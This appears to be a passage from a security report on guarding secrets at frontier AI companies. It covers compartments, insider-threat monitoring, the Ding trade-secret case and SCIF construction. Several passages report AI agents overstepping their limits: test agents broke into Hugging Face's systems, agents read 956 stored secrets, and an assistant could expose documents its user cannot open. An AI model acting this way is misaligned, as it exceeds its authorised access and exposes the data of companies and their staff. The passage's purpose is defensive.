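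### How OpenAI has divided its secrets

OpenAI's restrictions around o1 are the best-known example of compartmentalisation at a frontier AI company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report on the system, which OpenAI staff called "tenting". Only people authorised to know about a project could access its information, and the system kept each team's code, data and even conversations separate from those of other teams.

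The arrangement frustrated people and made collaboration between teams harder and slower. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later loosened the system by briefing more people on only the parts they needed. These accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, so several outlets repeating them doesn't make them more certain.

McKay says the tightening of the rules began in the summer of 2024 and accelerated in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had built cheaply. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Compartments make it harder to steal the methods behind a product, but they don't prevent distillation, because a competitor can collect the answers from the public product. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown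 signals new AI battle*, OpenAI denied responding to any specific breach.

A Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried by NDTV, describes OpenAI as a much more open company. Reuters's sources said employees could see much of one another's projects because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. In the past, it had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting service.

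OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models, such as their weights, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI may have put its most valuable projects in tents and left hundreds of lesser ones in the monorepo. Outsiders can't tell how much an employee could infer about the protected projects from the shared code.

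An earlier breach shows why company-wide access is risky even if every employee is honest. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, staff had discussed GPT-4 in channels that an intruder could read with any stolen employee account.

OpenAI reorganised its security in the second half of 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to NDTV, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the attack and an unreleased model's growing hacking ability as reasons for stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models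 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the changes included tighter network access and permissions across the company's research systems.

The company also declared an internal "code red" that brought together more than 250 people to work on hundreds of systems, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another such effort with the security firm Cathedral Systems. By 18 November the company had "significantly restructured" its internal research systems to isolate models from the internet and from the computers they run on, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

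Much of this work is about containing models and finding software flaws. It makes a compartment harder to break into, but someone still has to decide which employees may see which projects. OpenAI is working on that too. Its president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company's models continuously look for accounts with more access than they should have.

In late October 2026, Cathedral claimed to have hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data included business contacts and basic account records. Its description, as NDTV reports it, doesn't mention technical discussions. Anthropic applies the need-to-know principle to outsiders; for example, it withheld model architectures from METR's staff.

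Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential AI material, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026. He could hardly have gathered so much unless he had broad access or nobody noticed the copying for a long time. A compartment with a short access list addresses the first problem, and an alarm for unusual transfers addresses the second, but together they wouldn't stop an engineer from taking the secrets his own job requires.

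### AI assistants and agents as readers

For years, OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred thieves because it was so large, dense and complicated, but NDTV notes that AI agents can now sift through that much material. The volume of old chat messages and meeting notes no longer protects them either. An employee might have permission to open 100,000 documents but read only a few hundred in a year. An AI assistant can search them all in minutes and combine scattered facts into an answer that no single document contains. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of hiding the recorder at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' travel.

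A second weakness appears when the assistant can open documents that its user can't. A company may give its assistant one powerful account so that it can answer everybody's questions. If Dr Chen then asked about the training recipe, the assistant could fetch an ALPINE document that she isn't allowed to open and summarise it for her, while the access list would still show that she had no access.

The remedy is to let the assistant use a document only if the person asking could open it at that moment. The software should check this before it gives the document to the model, because a model that has read a secret may reveal it regardless of its instructions. It should check again for each question, because a search index that copied permissions last week will still serve documents to someone whose access the owner removed yesterday. The check should also cover search results, since even a title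 can reveal too much.

Shared conversations need a stricter rule. If five people are in a chat and only three may see a file, the assistant shouldn't use that file in an answer to all five. Any summary it saves must carry the restrictions of every document it drew on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar insight level 4 measure for ordinary files, in which the operating system marks copies and extracts of a sensitive file and blocks their export.

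Secret information is harder to restrict once a model has been trained on it, because no one can attach an access list to what the model has learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise against using highly sensitive insights indiscriminately to train models whose answers reach outsiders. They would keep a model trained on such material inside the same security boundary as the material. Within a company, that means only people cleared for everything in the training documents should use the model.

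Agents that write code also need tighter limits than their users, because someone may take over a user's account. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how they got from a flaw in OpenAI's public forum to the internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. The employee had connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the company's code, so the researchers could reach the code through the account. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access and stopped without reading the source code. Limiting Codex to the employee's own permissions would not have kept them out, because they controlled the employee's account.

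The damage then depends on how much that one account can read. GitHub lets a company limit an agent to selected repositories, but, as Plumb explains, it can't hide one folder of a repository from someone who can read the rest. Each compartment therefore needs its own repository. Requiring a colleague to approve every change doesn't help, because the agent can still read everything in the repository.

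Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, recommends that the security team start with the credential, the key or login an agent uses, and find out whose identity it represents, what it can read and change, and which other systems it can reach. He would give each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and the narrowest possible permissions. This is compatible with the rule about following the user's permissions, as long as the user's access remains the upper limit. An agent that Dr Chen asks to fix one program should have access only to that program, even though she can open 50.

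Agents can also search for secrets that nobody asked them to find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems during the July incident. A compartment's list should therefore include every agent with access and name a person responsible for each. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. It also tests the boundaries between agents directly by having teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

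### How compartments fail

A compartment can look sound on paper long after it has stopped working. Most failures leave signs that an owner can check for:

| Failure | How it shows | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The list only grows | Months of additions with no removals; members who haven't opened a file in 90 days | Remove anyone whose reason has expired |
| Executives are exempt | They have access but no signed agreement; their assistants can read the same messages | Apply the same briefing and list to them and their assistants |
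| Calendars give the subject away | A colleague outside the compartment can guess it from guests, titles and rooms | Hide these details and repeat the test |
| The boundary is too coarse | People request full access to obtain one number | Split the compartment or provide summaries |
| Staff work around the rules | Formal requests drop while the shared work continues; secret text turns up in private chats | Speed up approvals, then enforce the rules |
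| Old access survives | Someone off the list can still open a file or a door | Compare the list with actual permissions |
| The code name is common knowledge | People outside the compartment use it correctly | Choose a new name |
| An AI tool reveals too much | A test account without clearance gets a useful answer | Withdraw the tool's access until the filter works |
| The compartment never closes | Restrictions remain after someone has published the method | Close it at the review |

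Exempting executives is particularly damaging because they often see several compartments and discuss them with outsiders. Owners also find executives the hardest people to refuse. The company can avoid some awkward conversations by deciding in advance that rank alone never justifies access, and by letting owners refer disputes to someone senior outside the project.

The owner can test for calendar leaks by asking a trusted employee outside the compartment to spend an hour looking through the staff directory, the calendars and the list of chat channels, then write down a guess at what the project is and who works on it. If the guess is close, an intruder with an ordinary employee's account, or an AI agent with the same access, could work it out too.

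Workarounds are harder to detect because the people involved have reason to hide them. An owner can look for teams whose work obviously depends on each other but who haven't exchanged a logged summary in months. These teams are probably talking in the corridor because it takes five minutes instead of the three days needed for the official route, though they may have nothing to discuss. Punishing them without shortening the wait would likely just lead them to hide their conversations better.

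## Vetting and watching the people who know

Even a short access list can include someone who plans to steal or who later decides to. Companies therefore check people before hiring them, train them, monitor what they do on company systems, investigate leaks, and take precautions when they leave. The US Justice Department's published account of the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, shows in detail how several of these measures worked in practice.

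### Screening before hiring

A private employer in the United States may verify a candidate's identity, degrees, past jobs and right to work, call references, and search public records such as court files and company registers. If it pays an outside firm for a background report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to get the candidate's written permission first and to give them a copy before rejecting them because of the report. In California, employers generally have to make a conditional offer before they ask about criminal convictions. Federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests.

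A government security clearance goes much deeper. Candidates list their past addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and federal investigators check the answers against police and intelligence records that no company can search. They may also interview neighbours and former colleagues, and some agencies add a lie-detector test. A company can't order one of these investigations to protect its own trade secrets. Clearances are for government secrets, a federal agency has to sponsor the candidate, and normally only US citizens qualify. These limits are one reason a company would probably need government help to reach RAND's insight level 5.

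Less formal help is available now. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that regional FBI offices will brief AI developers on the insider threats their particular company may face.

Screening can catch a false CV or an undisclosed business, but not someone who decides to steal years later. Google hired Ding in 2019, and no one has shown that he was planning to steal then. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he first uploaded confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, he received emails offering him the post of chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, with a salary of roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. The Axios summary of the original charges wrongly put the first thefts in 2021 and after the offer.

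A company can repeat some of its questions, for example by asking everyone in a compartment to declare outside jobs and business interests each year. Ding never told Google about either of the Chinese companies he worked with. Even if he had lied on a yearly form, Google would have had a specific statement to check against public information.

### Training against elicitation

Someone who wants to know whether a laboratory has changed its training method might wrongly say that nobody has made the new approach work, and wait for a proud researcher to correct them. Flattery works similarly, as does sharing a small secret in the hope of hearing a bigger one.

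OpenAI trains staff with a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground, according to an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. The company also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. It repeats this advice on Slack.

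OpenAI illustrates its warning to staff about seduction with the story of an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign espionage operation sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man.

Friendly conversations about work are much more common than what happened in that story, and harder to judge. Nearly every parent at a playground who asks an engineer about their job is just a parent. Staff can't reliably pick out the spy, so training should focus on what they say to anyone. A prepared answer such as "I work on training software, but I can't go into detail" works equally well for a spy and a neighbour. Employees also need a quick way to report an odd conversation without getting into trouble for having said too much, since the person who slipped is often the only witness.

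The *Journal* relied on unnamed people who knew about the sessions, and its article gives no evidence of whether the sessions change employees' behaviour. A company could find out by hiring testers to approach its staff at conferences, then counting how many reveal something and how many report the approach.

A company may require this training and forbid staff to discuss its secrets with outsiders, but it may not forbid ordinary employees to discuss their pay and working conditions with one another. It also may not punish someone for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected crime, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects such disclosures. The government can ask more of people with clearances, who generally have to report certain foreign contacts and travel. A private company can write similar duties into its contracts,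 within the limits of employment and privacy law, but it can't check employees' reports against intelligence files.

### Monitoring access

American companies may generally inspect email, files and network traffic on their own systems, especially if employees have agreed to it in writing, but they may not break into an employee's personal account. In California, a company generally needs everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so it can't simply respond to hidden recorders by using its own.

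Google monitored its staff extensively, but Ding still copied files for almost a year. The table compares Google's controls, as the Department of Justice describes them, with what Ding did.

| Control at Google | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access to the trade secrets only for staff whose work involved them | Ding's work on data-centre software gave him legitimate access |
| Software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of the network | He copied text into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those |
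| Logs of uploads to online storage | The logs contained evidence of the uploads, but Google discovered the main batch only in December 2023 |
| Automatic limits on network access for staff travelling to China | He uploaded more files from Google's network while he was in China in December 2023 |
| Badge readers and cameras at entrances | A colleague scanned his badge on three days while he was away; Google noticed when investigators watched the footage |
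| A contract that ruled out conflicting outside work | He became chief executive of his own Chinese company without telling Google |

Converting the notes to PDFs, a simple technique, removed the link to the original files and helped the engineer evade immediate detection. The trial judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A better-prepared thief could presumably have done more damage.

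Google also had a system that compared the apparent locations of an employee's badge and computer. A badge scan in California and a login from China on the same day would trigger an alert. A traveller who lends out his badge to hide his absence can therefore expose himself, but only if he logs in from abroad and someone follows up the alert.

The defence disputed how tightly Google had restricted the material. It argued that a wide range of employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the defence, but the argument matters to any company that may have to go to court, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A long access list makes it harder to prove that the owner did so.

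### Why most alarms are false

A company might respond to the Ding case by making its monitoring more sensitive. Suppose the company has 5,000 staff, including five harmful insiders, and its software flags 90 per cent of those insiders and 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the harmful insiders and about 50 of the other 4,995 staff.

share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.95) = 8.3 per cent

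Only about one alarm in twelve identifies an insider, even though the software rarely flags any given innocent person, because innocent people far outnumber insiders. This estimate rests entirely on assumed figures and depends heavily on two of them.

| Insiders among 5,000 staff | Innocent staff flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
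| 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.5 | 250 | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 50 | 48% |

Repeating the test produces more false alarms. If the software checks everyone each month and its errors are independent from month to month, it will produce about 600 false alarms a year, and an innocent employee will have an 11 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, the software will tend to flag the same innocent people repeatedly, such as engineers who often move large files or work at night.

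A company that dismissed everyone its software flagged would therefore lose about 11 innocent people for each insider. An alarm justifies little more than a closer look at the records. At half a day each, 54 alarms take 27 working days to investigate, which one investigator can manage if the alarms are spread over a year but not if that many arrive every month.

The investigator can first check, without knowing the employee's name, whether the transfer fits their assigned work. Most cases should end there, with no interview and no mark on the employee's record. Before going further, the company should look for a second sign that doesn't depend on the first. If an independent check were as accurate as the software, it would leave an average of about four insiders and 0.5 innocent people. But if the second check also reacts to large downloads, it might clear only half of the innocent people,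 and six out of seven remaining suspects would be innocent.

Before an employee loses access or their job, they should hear the evidence and have a chance to explain it, and someone outside the investigation should make the decision. An urgent risk can justify suspending access first, preferably while still paying the employee and without telling colleagues about the suspicion.

A company can treat an employee fairly without accepting his explanation. Google detected Ding's uploads of 2 December 2023 and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything, and on the same day a colleague scanned Ding's badge in California.

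Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of another company. It then suspended his access and searched his network history, and only then discovered the earlier uploads of more than 1,000 files. The first alarm was reason enough to search that history three weeks earlier, and doing so would not have harmed an innocent employee.

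### Tracing a leak

Unlike an alarm, which is triggered by a person's behaviour, a leak investigation often starts with a newspaper article and has to work backwards. OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT for part of this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* explains that security staff give it the text of an article. ChatGPT then searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email for the published information, and identifies which files or channels contained it and who could open them.

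The claim comes from a single person, cited in Palazzolo's *Source* in the technology publication The Information. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The claim is plausible, since MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers* reported that OpenAI had advertised for investigators to find insider threats by combining data from several sources.

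Such a tool can save days of searching, but it mainly finds people who had access. Suppose 400 people could open the leaked document and 20 did so in the month before publication. If the leaker is one of the 20 and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 5 per cent chance of being the source. But the leaker may have heard the news in a meeting and never opened the document, in which case all 20 are innocent. A language model may also state its best guess confidently, so the investigator should see the underlying records and look for evidence that each suspect is innocent as well as evidence that they are guilty.

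Like any AI assistant with company-wide access, the tool can cross compartment boundaries. It may also read messages to lawyers or safety complaints unrelated to the leak. A company should limit each search to the channels relevant to the leaked facts, log every question, and require approval from someone outside the security team.

During an investigation, a private employer may examine work accounts and devices, interview staff and suspend them. Federal law allows it to request a lie-detector test only in narrow circumstances, such as an investigation of a specific loss in which it reasonably suspects the employee was involved. The employer can't search a home or force a storage company to open a private account. The FBI could do both with warrants, and in January 2024 it searched Ding's home and then two of his personal accounts.

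### Departure

People about to leave have a reason to copy their work, and they have much less to fear from their employer once they have gone. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, received an 18-month sentence for what Department of Justice prosecutors described as taking a trade secret "on his way out the door". A presidential pardon in January 2021 spared him from serving it.

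When someone resigns, the company can formally end their access to compartmented information, collect their devices and review their past file transfers. The review should cover the whole period in which they had access. Ding uploaded most of his files between May 2022 and May 2023 but didn't resign until 26 December 2023, so a search of his final 90 days would have missed them.

The end of his employment was also riskier than it looked. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had already promised in writing that he no longer had anything. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google staff collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January, and the FBI searched the home two days later.

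California law voids nearly all agreements not to join a competitor. A company there can sue a former researcher who takes documents or reveals trade secrets, but it usually can't stop them from working for a rival and using their general skill. The government has more control over people who have left classified work. Their duty of secrecy continues, some must submit their writing for review before publication, and they can go to prison for disclosing classified information.

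Ding's case ended with a much smaller penalty than the verdict suggested. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the others.

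On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, though Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

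The Justice Department is appealing too, against the dismissal of the espionage charges. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others in October. One of the four, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

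### The dispute over foreign nationals

Several Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a national security weakness, and allege that some of these employees pass secrets to Beijing. A government can threaten an employee's relatives at home or appeal to the employee's loyalty, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. China has also sent professional intelligence officers after American companies' secrets. The Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* describes the conviction of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, for attempted economic espionage.

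Officials can't use Ding's case as easily. He told investors that his company could copy and improve Google's computing platform, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme. But Chhabria saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". An ambitious engineer of any nationality might steal for similar reasons.

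The same judge had earlier said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. People of Chinese descent have particular reason to worry about unequal treatment. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, was criticized for years for casting suspicion on Chinese and Chinese American researchers. The Biden administration ended it in 2022, though The Wire China reports that the government promised to pursue such espionage in other ways.

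Companies also have a practical reason not to exclude foreigners. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many of them, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A company that turned these researchers away would lose their work, and some would join its Chinese competitors. Citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty either. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen and former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia.

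US law leaves companies little room for a general ban:

- **National origin.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with at least 15 staff from treating people worse because of where they or their ancestors came from. Closer monitoring of everyone born in China would probably break this rule. A limit on network access for anyone who travels to China, like Google's, applies to all staff.
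- **Citizenship.** The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents when they hire or dismiss. A law, regulation or government contract can create an exception. People on temporary work visas don't have this particular protection, though other civil rights laws may help them.
- **Export controls.** Showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents. Ding became one in 2021, before the first upload.
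- **Clearances.** If a job legally requires a clearance, an employer may reject someone who can't get one. The government may consider foreign ties when it decides.

Nationality also reveals little about an individual, as the base-rate calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff come from a country that worries the security team, and that these 1,000 are three times as likely as the others to be insiders. If there are five insiders, about two would be in this group and three outside it. Monitoring only the group would raise the share of correct alarms from one in twelve to about one in six, but it would miss most of the insiders and put 998 innocent people under suspicion. Even if members of the group were ten times as likely to be insiders, more than 99 per cent of them would be innocent.

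A company will learn more by asking everyone in a sensitive compartment about outside businesses, financial pressure and relatives whom a foreign government could threaten than by checking their passports. These questions also cover citizens with family abroad, whom a nationality rule would miss. The security argument is strongest for the few secrets that a powerful state would make a top priority, because successfully threatening a single researcher could be enough to obtain them. The company should seek government vetting for people with access to those secrets.

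## Rooms for sensitive conversations and work

The one-page record for LANTERN, the imaginary company's training method, allows people to discuss it in two closed meeting rooms. Closing the door does little if a colleague can follow the conversation from the corridor or someone has left a recorder under the table. Any company can afford to keep devices out, since this mostly takes rules and tidy rooms. Soundproofing depends on how the room is built, which costs more and is easier to get wrong.

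### What any company can do

The first step is to choose a room, preferably one in the middle of the company's own floor, with no outside windows and no wall shared with a lobby, a lift or another tenant.

The room should stay locked when nobody is using it, because someone left alone inside can hide a device in a minute. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends badge readers, biometric checks, guards and surveillance to control access to AI infrastructure. For a single meeting room, a lock that records every badge and a camera pointed at the door provide much of the same protection. The company needs both because the lock records only which badge opened the door, not who carried it, as Google found with Linwei Ding.

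The camera should be outside the room, since one inside could film the whiteboard or record speech. The company should keep the footage for longer than the interval between sweeps. If it sweeps every three months and deletes footage after 30 days, it may find a recorder that someone could have planted at any time in those three months, but have no footage from the first two.

The room needs only a plain table, chairs, a screen and a whiteboard. Every plant, picture frame and decorative lamp is one more thing to search. An inventory should list each object that has a cable or a battery, with its serial number and photographs showing where it belongs. The photographs should also cover the underside of the table and the back of the screen. Whoever opens the room can then compare it with the photographs in a couple of minutes and notice, for example, an extra power adapter.

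The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), the US government's building manual for SCIFs, requires a label for every cable that enters the room. Staff must remove unused wires, or strip, bundle and ground them if removal isn't feasible. A company can do much the same by taking out unused sockets, switching off spare network connections and blocking the USB ports on the screen and conference equipment.

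Personal phones, watches, earbuds and laptops should stay in lockers some distance from the door, because a phone just outside could pick up speech through a gap. Hearing aids and other medical devices need individual review, within the limits of disability law. The SCIF rules classify a calculator as low risk, a device whose microphone someone can physically disable as medium risk, and a smartphone as high risk. A ban on everything except equipment on the inventory is easier for staff to follow than these risk levels.

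Automatic note-takers can defeat these precautions even if nobody has planted a listening device. The software joins a call or picks up the conversation through a laptop's microphone, then stores a transcript on a server, perhaps an outside supplier's, where everyone on the calendar invitation may be able to read it. Administrators should disable such software on the room's equipment and the compartment's accounts, because someone will eventually forget to switch it off. Someone read in to the compartment can write the minutes instead.

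Remote participants can be overheard in a room that the company hasn't checked, so everyone should attend the most sensitive meetings in person. For other meetings, remote participants can join from another controlled room on company equipment and confirm who else is present. Staff should unplug the camera after each call, as the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires for ordinary videoconferencing in a SCIF.

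Visitors should sign a log that records their employer, their purpose and the times they arrived and left, and someone should stay with them throughout. Cleaners can work during office hours with an employee present, after staff have wiped the whiteboard and removed any papers. Technicians are harder to supervise. The SCIF rules require a technically knowledgeable escort for anyone without clearance who installs or repairs telecommunications equipment, because an escort who doesn't know what belongs inside a conference phone won't notice an extra part.

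An authorised participant can still carry a recorder in a pocket. Searching people at the door would help, but few companies would want to do that for every meeting.

### What a SCIF adds

Intelligence Community Directive 705 has governed SCIFs since May 2010. A government accrediting official approves the design before construction and inspects the finished room. A company with no government secrets can build to the same specification, but it has to judge the result itself. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as meeting SCIF standards may not meet them.

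The main requirements for a SCIF inside the United States are:

| Part of the room | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous barrier; the standard wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, with three layers of plasterboard, insulation between the studs and sealant along both edges | Stops sound from passing over a false ceiling and makes a break-in harder to hide |
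| Doors | One main entrance with an approved combination lock; doors that close automatically and that nobody can lift off their hinges from outside | Limits the ways in |
| Windows | As few as possible, and none that open; alarms on any within 18 feet of the ground | Prevents entry, overhearing and observation |
| Ducts | Sound treatment on all of them; generally bars, grilles or baffles in openings larger than 96 square inches, with a hatch for inspection | Blocks both sound and intruders |
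| Cables and power | As few entry points as possible; lines on the surface of treated walls instead of inside them | Keeps the barrier intact and makes additions visible |
| Alarms | A response within 15 minutes if secrets are in approved safes; within five if they are in the open and the building has no outer layer of protection | Limits the time an intruder has inside |

Builders have the best opportunity to hide a device, because they can put it inside a wall. The specification calls for a construction security plan before anyone awards the contract, and for regular inspections during the work. It recommends using American firms and citizens. An AI company that renovates a sensitive meeting room could at least check the contractor's staff and photograph the walls before the plasterboard covers them.

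Being allowed into a SCIF doesn't entitle someone to hear everything discussed there. The building may contain separate areas for different compartments, and these areas are of three types. In the first, people may read material on screens but not talk about it. The second is for discussion. The third also allows storage, so everyone who can enter it freely must be read in to every compartment whose material is kept there.

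A temporary secure working area is a lighter category for occasional use. People may handle compartmented secrets there for less than 40 hours a month, for up to a year, but may not store them. If people will discuss secrets in the room, it must meet the same sound standard as a permanent SCIF. Otherwise, it needs no special construction. A company that needs a secure room only for a monthly board meeting could use this model.

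### How much sound gets through a wall

The SCIF specification rates walls by sound transmission class (STC), a single number for how much a wall reduces sound across a range of pitches. The perimeter must meet Sound Group 3, which means STC 45 or better. Someone outside may then faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Conference rooms and other places with amplified speech must meet Sound Group 4, STC 50 or better, which makes even loud singing faint or inaudible.

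*An overview of STC mitigations and sound masking*, by Adamo Security, which builds such rooms, also gives STC 45 as the minimum. The changes announced in a later revision of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* were to the chapter on forms and plans, not the one on acoustics.

As a rule of thumb, ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels at a distance of one metre, and an ordinary office has about 40 decibels of background noise. Roughly:

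level outside = level inside − reduction by the wall

Speech at 60 decibels comes through a wall that removes 45 decibels at 15, and through one that removes 50 at 10. Both levels are at least 25 decibels below the office noise. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in sound energy, so the noise has more than 300 times the energy of the speech, and nobody outside will make out a word. A video call played at 75 decibels would come through at 30 or 25, so rooms with loudspeakers need the 50-decibel wall.

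The calculation assumes a wall without weak points. If a fraction *g* of its area is an open gap and the rest removes *R* decibels, then:

share of sound energy that gets through = *g* + (1 − *g*) × 10^(−*R*/10)

reduction = −10 × log₁₀(share)

In a wall four metres wide and 2.5 metres high, a one-centimetre gap under a one-metre-wide door takes up a thousandth of the area. The gap lets through about a thousandth of the sound energy that reaches the wall, while the rest of the wall, rated STC 45, lets through about one part in 32,000. The gap therefore lowers the whole wall's sound reduction from 45 decibels to 30. The table shows the level outside when people talk at 60 decibels inside.

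| Weak point | Outside an STC 45 wall | Outside an STC 50 wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 decibels | 10 decibels |
| Gap of 1 millimetre under the door | 21 | 20 |
| Well-sealed office door that removes only 25 decibels | 28 | 28 |
| Gap of 1 centimetre under the door | 30 | 30 |
| Open duct, 20 by 30 centimetres, to the next room | 38 | 38 |

With a one-centimetre gap, the better wall makes almost no difference, so a company that adds plasterboard but keeps the old door wastes most of what it spends. The duct is even worse, although it is slightly too small to need bars against intruders. At 38 decibels, the speech is nearly as loud as the office noise, and a listener could follow much of it.

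These figures are approximate. A long duct with bends absorbs some sound, so the table shows nearly the worst case, but someone standing beside a gap hears more than the average for the room. People inside may raise their voices by 10 decibels. The noise outside may also drop to 30 decibels at night when the ventilation stops, and then even the gap under the door could let someone outside understand a conversation.

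Sound can also get around a good wall through the floor, the ceiling or the frame of the building. *Ear to the Ground*, from a firm of acoustical consultants, lists these paths and vibration among the things a SCIF's designer has to examine. In an ordinary office, the most likely cause is a wall that stops at the false ceiling.

A wall's laboratory rating (STC) does not guarantee a quiet room, and a guide from the RCMP, Canada's federal police, notes that project specifications have sometimes misused it. The American specification requires a test of the finished room. In one method, testers place a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet above the floor, then measure the sound at several points along the walls, doors and vents. In another, they measure the reduction in sound between the room and the adjoining space, which must be 40 decibels for Sound Group 3 and 45 for Group 4.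 Ordinary speech may therefore reach the other side of an approved wall at 20 decibels for Group 3 or 15 for Group 4, well below office noise.

A company without instruments can test a room by having one person read an unfamiliar text aloud inside while another listens at the door, walls and vents and writes down every word they catch. If the room fails, the usual remedies are door seals, a lined duct or a heavier door. The company can also use sound masking, which plays noise through loudspeakers near the weak points. Adamo Security describes masking as quicker and easier than rebuilding the walls. The company should raise the masking volume until nobody outside can understand the speech, and add the loudspeakers to the list of equipment checked in a sweep.

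All these tests assume an unaided human ear. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says its acoustic rules aim to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception with technical equipment. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) calls a properly built SCIF "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques", which overstates the protection against acoustic eavesdropping and against a recorder that someone has already brought inside.

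### Compromising emanations

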